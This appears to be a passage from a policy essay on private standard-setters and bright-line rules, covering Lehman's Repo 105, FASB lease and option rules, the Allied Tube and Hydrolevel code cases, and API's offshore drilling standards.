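1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities, mainly government bonds, for every $100 in cash. It agreed to buy them back, usually seven to ten days later.
2. Lehman reasoned that $100 covered only about 95% of the cost of replacing the securities, so it had given up control of them. It recorded a sale, took the securities off its balance sheet and recorded no debt for the cash.
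3. It used the cash to pay off other short-term debts. Its reported assets and debts both fell.
4. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed money, bought the securities back and returned them to its balance sheet.

Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to certify these deals as sales. It obtained an opinion under English law from Linklaters, a London firm, and moved American securities to its London subsidiary for the transactions.

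Lehman used Repo 105 to reduce its net leverage, which it defined as its assets, minus certain categories, divided by its tangible equity. For example, a bank with $450 billion of such assets and $27 billion of equity has a ratio of 16.7. If it raises $50 billion through Repo 105 and pays off other debts, its assets fall to $400 billion and the ratio falls to 14.8. If it does the same with an ordinary repo, the securities stay on the balance sheet and the ratio remains 16.7. Lehman could manipulate the ratio even though it is calculated by simple division and does not depend on a bank's own risk models.

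The examiner appointed in Lehman's bankruptcy calculated how far it did so. The amounts include similar deals that used shares instead of bonds.

| End of quarter | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

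Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted in its working papers that a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually material. Repo 105 changed the ratio by at least 17 times that amount. Lehman's use of Repo 105 was also about twice its own $25 billion limit in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

Lehman could have borrowed the same money more cheaply through ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders. Staff who mentioned financing as a purpose of the deals agreed that the main purpose was to meet balance-sheet targets. Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president two months later, called the practice "another drug we r on" in an April 2008 email.

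The examiner did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with Statement No. 140. He found enough evidence to support claims against Lehman's executives because the bank had hidden the practice from investors. Its published accounts stated that it treated repos as loans. On this view, the accounts could have been misleading even if every deal satisfied FASB's test.

Repo 105 is weaker evidence against bright-line tests than it first appears. FASB gave 98% as an example, not a fixed limit, and wrote that applying "substantially all" required judgment. Lehman turned this passage into its own bright line by treating any bond deal at 105 or above as a sale. By late 2007, its staff believed that no other large investment bank still used such deals, though the examiner did not verify this. If they were right, Lehman's rivals could have used the same accounting treatment but by then were not doing so.

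### How long the repairs took

FASB dealt with the 3% rule in January 2003, just over a year after Enron collapsed, by issuing new guidance for entities of this kind. It revised the guidance that December. Companies now had to consider who bore an entity's risks and received its rewards, as well as who held the votes.

FASB amended its repo rules in April 2011, about ten years after Lehman introduced Repo 105 and two and a half years after the bank failed. FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011) removed the collateral test and the 98% example. The board decided that control should depend on a bank's contractual rights and duties, regardless of whether the bank held enough cash to replace the securities. A bank that must buy back the same securities at a fixed price therefore records a loan, however much collateral it hands over. Accounting Today's *FASB Changes Rules for Lehman-like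 Repo Agreements* linked the change directly to Lehman's conduct. The amendment applied to reporting periods that began on or after December 15, 2011.

Changing the lease rules took far longer. FASB and its international counterpart began a joint project in 2006, a year after the SEC's staff recommended reconsidering the rules. They published three documents for comment, received more than 1,700 letters and held over 200 meetings with companies and users of accounts. The new standard requires companies to put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet (FASB, 2016). It took effect for public companies in financial years beginning after December 15, 2018, about 42 years after FAS 13.

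Dynamic adoption doesn't make the private body revise its standard. FASB could have changed the 75% and 90% figures at any time, without the slow federal rulemaking that held OSHA back. FASB and other standard-setters did add guidance when companies found ways around their rules, but companies then designed new deals around the guidance.

The new standard changed companies' behaviour again. *Leasing Loses Altitude While Ownership Takes Off* (Li and Venkatachalam, 2024) compared public airlines with private ones, which had longer to comply. Between 2016 and 2018, public airlines cut their use of operating leases by about seven to ten percentage points relative to private airlines and owned more of their aircraft. Public and private airlines differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the old accounting treatment was one reason airlines leased so many aircraft.

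*Economic consequences of operating lease recognition* (Ma and Thomas, 2022) finds that lessees reduced their long-term operating leases after FASB issued the standard, but spent more on buying assets and made more use of short-term leases. Leases of 12 months or less can still stay off the balance sheet. So can many payments that vary with sales or use, which FASB exempted after companies said they were hard to estimate. The increase in short-term leases is what one would expect if some companies were avoiding the new threshold, but it isn't proof, because a short lease can also be a sensible business choice.

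### Pressure from companies and Congress

Companies went to Congress despite FASB's formal independence. In 1993, FASB proposed that companies record the value of share options granted to employees as an expense. Under the existing rule, a company usually recorded no expense for an option if the employee's purchase price was at least the market price on the grant date. An option to buy a $50 share for $50 counted as free, although investors would pay for the same right because the share price might rise.

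Technology companies, which paid many employees in options, objected strongly. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88–9 for a non-binding resolution against the proposal, and FASB dropped the requirement that December. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to record the expense but let them disclose it in the notes instead. FASB did not require companies to record the expense until 2004, after the accounting scandals had weakened the opposition.

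One serious argument against the proposal was that the value of an employee's option is uncertain, since the employee may leave before using it and usually cannot sell it. But recording no cost amounted to estimating the cost at zero, which was almost certainly too low. The ten-year delay let companies that paid employees in options keep reporting higher profits than if they had paid the same amount in cash.

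Accounting rules required banks to report many securities at fair value, roughly the price they would fetch in a sale, and prices had collapsed during the financial crisis. On March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if FASB did not change the rules soon. FASB published proposals within a week and approved changes on April 2. The changes gave banks more freedom to give less weight to prices from distressed sales and kept part of the losses on some debt securities out of reported profits.

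Banks argued that panic prices understated what their securities would eventually pay, which was probably true of some securities. Critics replied that investors most need current prices when a bank may be in trouble. FASB took three weeks to grant the relief banks wanted, but about ten years to finish a lease standard that many companies opposed. The lease project was larger and more complicated, but the difference in speed also suggests that a private standard-setter can act fastest when the firms it regulates want the change.

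### Why companies ask for numbers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to study whether American accounting should rely more on principles. In 2003 its staff recommended standards that state a clear objective, allow few exceptions and avoid percentage tests. They argued that financial engineers can use bright-line tests to work out how to game a standard. A board can also agree on a principle faster than on detailed rules for every kind of deal, and accountants can apply it to deals nobody had foreseen.

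The main reply is that companies and auditors want the numbers. SEC staff acknowledged in a 2005 report that American accounting contains so many bright lines and exceptions because the people who use the standards asked for them. An auditor who approves a lease at 89% can point to the rule if investors later sue, while one who decides that a lease does not transfer "most" of the risks of ownership must defend that judgment in court after the company has failed. The question was still open in 2008, when an SEC advisory committee included bright lines in its work on reducing complexity (SEC, 2008).

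Vague tests also produce inconsistent accounts. Under an older FASB standard, a company recorded a liability for an uncertain loss, such as a lawsuit, only if the loss was "probable" and the company could estimate the amount. The SEC's staff found that accountants disagreed about how likely a loss had to be to count as probable, although all put the level well above 50%. Two companies facing identical lawsuits could therefore report different liabilities even if neither was trying to mislead anyone.

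For some risks, a company can report an amount that rises gradually with the odds of loss, so there is no threshold to stay below. Suppose a company guarantees a loan and faces a 5% chance of paying $100,000 and a 10% chance of paying $75,000. Under the "probable" test it would record nothing, because the total chance of loss is only 15%. Since 2002, FASB has required companies to record many guarantees at fair value, which here would be about $12,500 (5% of $100,000 plus 10% of $75,000). But someone must estimate the odds, and a company that wants to report less debt can choose optimistic estimates.

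FASB's 2016 lease standard combines these approaches. Companies still classify leases, now by asking whether a lease covers a "major part" of an asset's life or "substantially all" of its value. But FASB's guidance accepts 75% and 90% as reasonable ways to apply those words, so the old numbers remain in use. They matter less because both kinds of lease now appear on the balance sheet. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin found in *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?* that companies whose borrowing costs are sensitive to debt still have a reason to prefer operating leases, but a weaker one than under FAS 13.

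## Building, electrical and boiler codes: who sits on the drafting committee

American states and cities usually enact model codes drafted by private organisations instead of writing their own rules for framing a roof, wiring a house or fitting a boiler. Unlike FASB, these organisations depend heavily on volunteers, some of whom work for firms that make or install the products the codes cover. Two Supreme Court cases describe in detail how such firms used a code-writing body against a competitor.

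### How a model code becomes law

| Organisation | Main codes | Who decides on the text |
|---|---|---|
| International Code Council (ICC) | International Building Code, International Residential Code | Committees recommend, then government officials vote |
| National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) | National Electrical Code | In 1980, an expert panel, then the members at an annual meeting |
| American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) | Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code | Committees of volunteers from industry and government |

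The ICC brought together three regional code organisations in 1994 and published its first national set of codes in 2000. It revises them every three years. In a letter to Congress, the International Code Council (2021) described the cycle:

1. Anyone may propose a change.
2. A committee hears testimony and approves, amends or rejects the proposal. Its members come from government, from users such as building owners and insurers, and from producers such as builders and manufacturers.
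3. Anyone may comment on the committee's decision. Government officials debate the comments at a public hearing and settle what goes to the final vote.
4. Officials vote online. Only people who work for public safety agencies and have no financial stake in the result may take part.

States and cities then usually enact a single edition (static adoption), often with amendments. In 2021 the ICC reported that all 50 states used its codes at the state or local level and that 49 used its residential code.

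A model code can also determine whether a product succeeds, even if no legislature adopts the code. In the 1980s, private testing laboratories would not normally certify an electrical product that fell outside the National Electrical Code. Many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not conform to the code, and many contractors would not install such a product.

### The vote on plastic conduit

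Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel. Indian Head, a manufacturer, had begun to offer conduit made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic, which it said was more pliable, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. But there was scientific reason to worry that burning PVC might release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

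Indian Head asked the NFPA to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 edition of the electrical code. The responsible panel first refused. It changed its mind in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals' *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the NFPA's next annual meeting.

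Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, planned its response with other steel companies and sales agents, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). The group recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits' votes, it would have passed by about 390 to 164.

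The NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had not broken any rules, although it had got around them. Indian Head sued under antitrust law. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

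Allied argued that it was immune. Under *Noerr*, a 1961 precedent, companies may jointly lobby the government for laws that hurt their competitors. Since states and cities enacted the electrical code almost automatically, Allied said, packing the NFPA's meeting was a form of lobbying. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because no government had given the NFPA official authority and some of the people voting had a financial interest in the result. A company with such an interest loses its immunity when it takes part in the decision itself, but it can still lobby legislators or argue its case before the committee.

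Justice White, dissenting, thought the distinction between lobbying a legislature and lobbying the NFPA was unworkable. He argued that Allied would have had full immunity, whatever its motive, if it had told a state legislature that plastic conduit was dangerous, and that nearly every state was going to copy the NFPA's text anyway. The majority partly conceded the point, describing the case as close to the line.

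The damages covered only the harm that the code caused in the market by itself, because Indian Head sought nothing for its losses where governments had written the exclusion into law. The Court accepted that the code's effect came mainly through adoption by governments, so the ruling deters companies from packing a meeting but leaves much of the resulting harm uncompensated.

Steel's advantage was temporary, since the NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 edition and for all buildings in 1987. The vote thus delayed Indian Head by one edition for low buildings and two for tall ones, plus however long each state took to adopt the new text. The staged approval suggests that the worry about tall buildings was at least partly sincere.

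### A letter about boilers

Established firms can also use a code against a rival without changing its text. A low-water fuel cutoff shuts off the fuel before a boiler runs dry, because a dry boiler can overheat or explode. ASME's code required the device to act "when the surface of the water falls to the lowest visible part" of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when a small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced an electronic cutoff. Some versions had a time delay to keep ordinary turbulence in the water from repeatedly switching the fuel on and off.

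In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer, switched to Hydrolevel. A teaching case from Texas A&M University, *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), describes what followed. McDonnell & Miller's head of research, John James, also sat on the ASME subcommittee for heating boilers and had played a leading part in writing the relevant section of the code. He and the company's head of sales took the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, to dinner in Chicago. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company, agreed that the code ruled out a delay.

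James then drafted a letter asking ASME for an interpretation, without naming Hydrolevel, and Hardin suggested changes. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, the responsible chairman. He wrote the reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, and it went out on ASME stationery, stating that a cutoff must operate immediately. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product broke the code, which 46 states had adopted.

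It is debatable whether the product broke the code. The code governed where the device should be mounted and when it should act, so a delayed cutoff mounted high enough might have stopped the fuel in time. When Hydrolevel asked for a correction in 1972, the full subcommittee confirmed part of Hardin's answer. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, stayed out of the discussion but helped draft the response.

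Hydrolevel sued all three organisations and eventually went bankrupt. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME refused to settle, arguing that it had gained nothing and should not be liable for volunteers who misused their positions. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. Hardin had appeared to speak for ASME, and customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety. The Court reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that a narrower rule would reward it for not knowing what its committees did. After a second trial on damages, ASME paid $4.75 million.

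ASME then changed its procedures. At least five people must now review an interpretation, up from two, and ASME publishes interpretations that it once sent only to the person who asked. Committee members sign a pledge on conflicts of interest. EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal* reports that the NFPA has also cited antitrust law in defending its internal appeals system.

### Seats reserved for home builders

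A New York Times investigation revealed a written agreement that guaranteed the home-building industry four of the 11 voting seats on two ICC code committees, as summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change*. The builders needed only two more votes for a majority. In return for the seats, the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) promised to support later codes, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes*.

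A 2002 agreement between the International Code Council (ICC) and the National Association of Home Builders reserves one-third of the voting seats on the residential code committees for the association's nominees. The ICC's board extended the agreement in May 2011 to the energy code, which sets requirements for insulation, heating and lighting. The ICC gave the agreement to Congress in 2021. Other trade groups have similar arrangements. The swimming-pool industry nominates a third of the pool committee, and the American Gas Association proposes half of the fuel gas committee.

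Critics point to the slowdown in energy savings. Compared with the 2006 edition, the 2009 edition was 11% more efficient and the 2012 edition was 37% more efficient. The 2015 and 2018 editions then improved efficiency by only about 1%, according to DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights*. The timing is consistent with the 2011 extension having caused the slowdown, but also with the committee having already taken the cheapest savings by 2012.

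The ICC replied that its board approves every nominee and that officials have the final vote. The next edition, in 2021, partly supports that defence, since expected savings in homes rose by 8–14% while the builders still had their seats. But that result led to a dispute over city officials' right to vote, and four appeals followed. The ICC's appeals board recommended moving the energy code to a different procedure, in which no interest group may dominate and officials no longer cast the deciding vote on their own.

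The ICC adopted the change. No group now has reserved seats on the energy code, although NAHB keeps its seats on the residential code, an ICC vice-president told Green Building Advisor (*Code writers adopt new rules*). The builders lost their guaranteed places on the energy code, but officials also lost the power they had just used to outvote them. It is hard to say which side gained more.

### New editions and old laws

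The model codes are revised every three years, but the law can still fall far behind them. According to the ICC's 2021 letter, about a third of states still used the 2009 edition of the energy code or had amended a later one in ways that affected efficiency, and seven had no statewide energy code. The letter also cites a federal estimate that 30% of new construction had gone up in places with no building code or one not updated since 2000. Federal criteria for some government-backed mortgages were still tied to the 2009 energy code. The ICC had an interest in stressing these gaps, since it sells the codes and was asking Congress for $200 million to speed up adoption.

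Grants seem to encourage states to adopt energy codes. In September 2009, only two states met the efficiency level of that year's code. Congress had offered $3.1 billion in energy grants to states that agreed to adopt it, and by January 2011 nearly a third had done so.

Two large states have since paused many updates to their residential building codes. In 2023 North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto and passed House Bill 488, which blocks stricter energy rules for new houses until 2031. California's Assembly Bill 130, signed in June 2025, bars state agencies and local governments from adopting most new residential building standards between October 2025 and June 2031, with exceptions for emergencies and some fire protection. Supporters of both laws argued that frequent changes make housing more expensive. The legislatures stopped these updates deliberately, whereas OSHA's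 chemical limits stayed the same because they were too difficult to change.

The evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Housing Prices Change with Building Codes?* examined 45 state adoptions of new residential codes, using home sales from 2011 to 2022 and adjusting for each home's size, age and location. Most adoptions had no statistically significant effect on new-home prices, and the overall effect was indistinguishable from zero. Builders near the border between North and South Carolina did not appear to move across it when one state updated its code.

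The International Code Council's *Building Codes* promotes this result more strongly, reporting that prices fell after 32 adoptions and rose after two. It is hard to see why a stricter code would make homes cheaper, so the many decreases may reflect something the comparison missed.

California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, describes research that reached a different result by pricing 49 components of a 30-unit apartment building in the largest city of each state. Code changes between 2012 and 2021 raised the rent a developer needs to break even by an amount equal to 5.86% of renters' income in Charleston, West Virginia, and 2.28% in Washington, D.C. This can be consistent with the earlier result, which concerns house prices rather than the cost of building apartments, because landowners may absorb some of a builder's extra costs by accepting less for their land.

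### What Florida's code prevented

Florida is the best-studied case of what a building code achieves. Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes there in 1992 and put 11 insurers out of business. It also exposed poor construction and lax enforcement. The state responded with the Florida Building Code of 2001, which took effect in 2002. The code drew on the ICC's model codes and added special rules for the windiest counties, according to NAHB's *Results*.

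*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used insured losses from 2001 to 2010 to compare Florida homes built before and after the statewide code. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, the data covered about 12.5% of the state's homes, and the analysis accounted for wind speed and duration in 18 storms. *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021) reports that homes built to the new code suffered 53% less damage. They were also less likely to produce a claim at all, which brought the full reduction to 72%. If the two effects multiply, a claim was about 40% less likely (1 − 0.28/0.47).

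The code added about $1.66 per square foot to the cost of a new home, or $3,254 for an average home of 1,960 square feet. An earlier version of the research estimated that the code saved $10,093 in damage per home over ten years, about three times its cost. Estimates of the benefit over a home's lifetime range from $2.37 per dollar spent, in that version, to $7.93, depending on the assumptions and the losses counted. Seven hurricanes struck Florida in those ten years, so the code would have saved less in a calmer decade. *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk* (2019) also found that the code passed a cost-benefit test, except where owners used a more expensive form of impact protection.

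Old homes have old roofs, so comparing them with new homes can confuse the effect of the code with the effect of roof age. Wolf and Takeuchi, in *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?* (2026), dealt with this by concentrating on homes built just before and just after the code took effect. To find homes with roofs damaged by Hurricane Irma, which hit the state in 2017, they searched satellite and drone images for the blue tarpaulins owners use to cover damage. They also included homes that received a roofing permit within a year of the storm.

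Their data covered more than a million homes in eight counties. According to PreventionWeb's *Assessing hurricane wind damage from above*, homes built under the new code were about 22% less likely to suffer wind damage, and the damage was about 27% less severe. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect. In counties that had used the older Standard Building Code, Irma damaged 6.8% of homes built shortly before the change and 4.0% of those built shortly after, a 41% lower rate. Differences in the homes' age and other characteristics probably account for much of the gap between 41% and 22%. The 72% figure may therefore also be too high, although it measures both the size and frequency of losses and comes from different storms.

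Wolf and Takeuchi also tested later editions of Florida's code, which helps show how much harm freezing a code does. The 2004 edition reduced damage further, by 1.6 percentage points more in the Standard Building Code counties than elsewhere. The 2007 and 2010 editions had little or no detectable effect. For wind, most of the benefit seems to have come from adopting a strong code and improving it once. But Irma damaged only 1.5–2.1% of the newest homes in the samples, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect, and a stronger storm might have revealed one.

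The same may not be true of other hazards. According to NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience*, houses built in California in 2008 or later are about 40% less likely to burn down in a wildfire than 1990 houses with the same exposure. Older homes within 33 feet of a newer one also survive slightly more often. Buyers have little reason to pay to protect their neighbours' homes, which is an argument for making such protection compulsory.

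Builders can also treat a code as a target. In 2017 the Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Houston's Building Codes Either* raised the possibility that codes had encouraged builders to meet the government's minimum and pay less attention to the actual hazard. This is a milder problem than companies designing leases around FASB's 90% test, because a house that only just meets a wind rule is still stronger, provided the rule measures something that matters in a storm.

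### Who may read the law

Code-writing organisations sell copies to help pay for the drafting, and they claim copyright even after a government has enacted the text. Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, tested this claim when he posted the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. Both had adopted a model code from one of the organisations that later joined the ICC. In 2002 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the text had entered the public domain as the law of those towns, although the publisher kept its copyright in the text as a model code.

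Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled more narrowly in 2023. ASTM, the NFPA and a third publisher had sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts legal documents online. The court held that free, non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use, an exception to copyright. It did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

Publishers mainly argue that if anyone may copy an enacted code, sales could fall, and taxpayers or the regulated industries would have to pay for drafting. Larger contributions from industry could make the problems of *Allied Tube* worse. The ICC and the NFPA already let people read many of their codes online for free, usually without the right to print or copy them. The Pro Codes Act, which failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in 2024, would have protected copyright in enacted standards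 if publishers offered this kind of access.

A homeowner who wants to check one rule can simply read the code on the publisher's website. That access is less useful to a small manufacturer or a critic who wants to compare editions, or to quote a threshold at length and show why it is wrong. The ICC's codes also refer to more than 1,500 other standards, so the threshold a product must meet may be in a document from a different publisher.

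Hydrolevel's engineers could read the boiler code, but the company also needed to know about Hardin's letter. It learned of the letter only in early 1972, months after he wrote it, because a former customer happened to have a copy.

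## Offshore drilling: standards written by the industry's own lobby

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association and main lobbyist, writes many of the standards that the U.S. government adopts for offshore drilling. This puts oil companies in a stronger position than the steel producers, who had to recruit 230 voters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. API's members know that the government may turn the advice they draft into a legal requirement, which gives them a reason to draft it loosely.

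### How API standards enter the law

API began in 1919 as an association to promote the oil industry's interests, and it published its first standard, on threads for drill pipe, in 1924. It has since developed nearly 700 standards and recommended practices, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023).

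The Interior Department regulates drilling on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal waters. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) handled this until 2010, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) later took over. The department's offshore rules now incorporate 125 industry standards, according to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). This is static adoption, but BSEE's staff help revise the standards, and BSEE may ask for a new one after an accident or when technology changes.

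Some updates are routine, such as the MMS (2010) rule that adopted revised editions of incorporated documents. It took effect on May 28, 2010, while oil was still escaping from the Deepwater Horizon well. API's safety management standard had a very different history.

### A voluntary standard in place of a rule

In July 1991, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) proposed that every operator (the company that holds the lease) run a safety management programme with written procedures, training, accident investigations and plans for correcting problems. The American Petroleum Institute (API) asked MMS to postpone the rule so that it could write its own standard. MMS agreed and joined the drafting. The standard's foreword also credits the Offshore Operators Committee and the associations of drilling contractors and offshore companies.

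API published the result, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), in 1993 as guidance. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the 2004 edition described what operators "should" do and seldom what they "shall" do (CSB, 2016). RP 75 drew partly on API's 1990 standard on process hazards, which explicitly aimed to prevent catastrophic releases, but RP 75 had no such aim and set no goal for reducing risk. Operators were to analyse hazards and reduce them "where unacceptable", but each operator decided what counted as unacceptable. That word was the closest RP 75 came to a safety threshold, and a regulator had little basis for disputing how a company applied it.

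MMS monitored operators' voluntary adoption of RP 75 for the next decade. In 1994 it announced a two-year trial. In 1996, after two annual surveys conducted with API, it reported that operators were "well on their way" and expected many to finish adopting it within another year or two. It put off deciding whether to make the programme mandatory.

MMS returned to the question in 2006 with a study of 310 incidents, which had killed 13 people and injured 97. Most had contributing causes in four areas that RP 75 covers: hazard analysis, equipment condition, operating procedures and "management of change" (checking the risks of a change before making it). MMS proposed a mandatory rule in June 2009.

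API opposed the proposal. As Delimatsis and colleagues recount, it argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could suit each company's culture, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. At a workshop that September, the Offshore Operators Committee, whose members included BP, compared the proposal to a hurricane: "Both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from!"

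### What changed after the blowout

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. The accident killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over 86 days. MMS's renamed successor published the safety management rule that October, more than 19 years after the first proposal, and the rule took effect on November 15 (BOEMRE, 2010).

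The rule made the 2004 edition of RP 75 binding. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, report that companies had never fully embraced the standard while it was voluntary, so the mandate probably raised the minimum. But API had left a risk goal out of the standard, and making the standard binding did not add one.

In 2013 the regulator, by then BSEE, added four requirements of its own. Workers gained authority to stop dangerous work, and operators had to establish who had the final say on a rig, involve employees in the programme and provide a way to report unsafe conditions. BSEE also stopped letting operators audit themselves, because the first round of audits had been too inconsistent for it to judge many of the programmes.

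API regained a role through the accreditation of the new auditors. It had set up the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, and in 2015 BSEE made the centre the only body that accredits auditors. API approves the centre's board members and annual plans. BSEE's rules also incorporate several of the centre's standards. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API had more influence after the disaster than before, as a supervisor as well as a rule-maker. They also credit the centre with making the audits more consistent.

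BSEE has mostly penalized operators for late or missing paperwork. In November 2013 it cited 12 operators and ordered five of them to halt operations because they had not submitted audits and audit plans. A 2019 enforcement policy kept that emphasis.

By the third round of audits, which operators completed by early 2019, every operator in the review had a written programme. Half of all deficiencies were failures to carry out what the programmes required. More than 60% fell into five areas, including all four that MMS had identified in 2006. This pattern gives some support to API's warning about plans on paper, although auditors may simply look hardest at those areas. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, had also adopted policies on process safety (preventing major accidents such as explosions). According to CSB, they did not apply these policies at Macondo.

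### The "lowest common denominator"

In January 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that lobbying had compromised the American Petroleum Institute (API) as a standard-setter. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly failed to reflect best practice. One described them as the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost all operators could readily reach. The commission held that these weak standards had undermined the whole federal regulatory system, because the Interior Department based its rules on them.

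API replied the same day. Erik Milito, its director for exploration and production, said the commission had done "a great disservice" to the industry's workers by judging an entire industry on one incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). He added that companies had already acted to improve safety.

The objection about a single incident is only partly fair, because the commission also listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of wells in the Gulf. Its evidence on API's drafting is thinner, since it rests on what officials said rather than on a comparison of successive editions. Two of its clearest examples of poor regulation were gaps in the federal rules. MMS had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, which seals it against oil and gas, and none for the negative-pressure test that checks whether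 the seal holds. These gaps show that MMS regulated too little, but not that API had weakened any standard. CSB's reading of RP 75 is better evidence of weak drafting, though it covers only one document.

A standard that almost every company can meet gives the most careful ones little advantage. Exxon introduced its own safety management system in 1992, after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, and many operators in the Gulf already worked under stricter systems in the North Sea and Canada. These companies could probably have met a mandatory rule in the 1990s without much trouble. The delay was more useful to companies that had no such system, so in this case the weak standard seems to have protected laggards more than it entrenched the largest firms.

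### Why the standard was weak

API wrote RP 75 while a mandatory rule was pending, so the prospect of legal force probably influenced the text. But the drafters had mixed incentives, because they needed a document good enough to persuade MMS to drop its rule and mild enough to accept if MMS later adopted it. The word "should" is normal in a recommended practice, so it does not prove that anyone softened the text. Early drafts would be better evidence, as would comparing API standards that regulators cite with ones they don't.

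API's standards could have been undemanding even if nobody had expected them to become law, because its members had to agree on them. If nearly every company has to accept a standard, the least capable companies have the most influence over how strict it is. The commission called API "culturally ill-suited" to lead a safety revolution because it works by consensus. But consensus better explains why standards would be low than why they would decline, and the officials who spoke to the commission described a decline.

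The commission preferred the model of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects every nuclear site every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. It shares the grades with the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a plant graded 4 must explain the result. An industry insurer charges the best plants lower premiums. INPO can aim for excellence because a federal agency sets the legal requirements separately, which fits the idea that drafters write less demanding standards when they expect them to become law. But INPO also had only 26 member utilities, with similar technology and a shared insurer, so the comparison cannot establish that this separation is the cause.

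The evidence that MMS was too weak is stronger. According to the National Academies, the commission found that MMS had too few staff with the expertise to enforce its rules and assess the risks of the procedure under way at Macondo. MMS had also set aside its own proposal in 1991 in favor of API's request, and it didn't try again for 15 years.

Between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Regulators around the world use API's standards, so the standards alone probably don't explain the gap. However, death rates are a poor guide to blowout risk. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period that included the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

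The most likely explanation is that the need for consensus kept RP 75 modest and that MMS lacked the expertise, and perhaps the political strength, to demand more. The fear that RP 75 would gain legal force is easier to see in API's long campaign against a mandate than in the document's wording.

### Making operators justify their own safety measures

Britain changed its offshore rules after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there must produce a "safety case", a document that explains why their operation is safe enough. CSB describes how such a system works:

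1. The government sets the goal, which is to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".
2. The operator identifies every major hazard and explains how its equipment, procedures and management will meet the goal.
3. The regulator assesses this explanation before hazardous work begins.
4. The regulator then audits the operator against its own document and can press for improvements if the measures prove inadequate.

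Norway uses a related system. Both countries also give workers a formal role alongside companies and the regulator, which American offshore law did not do when the CSB compared the systems.

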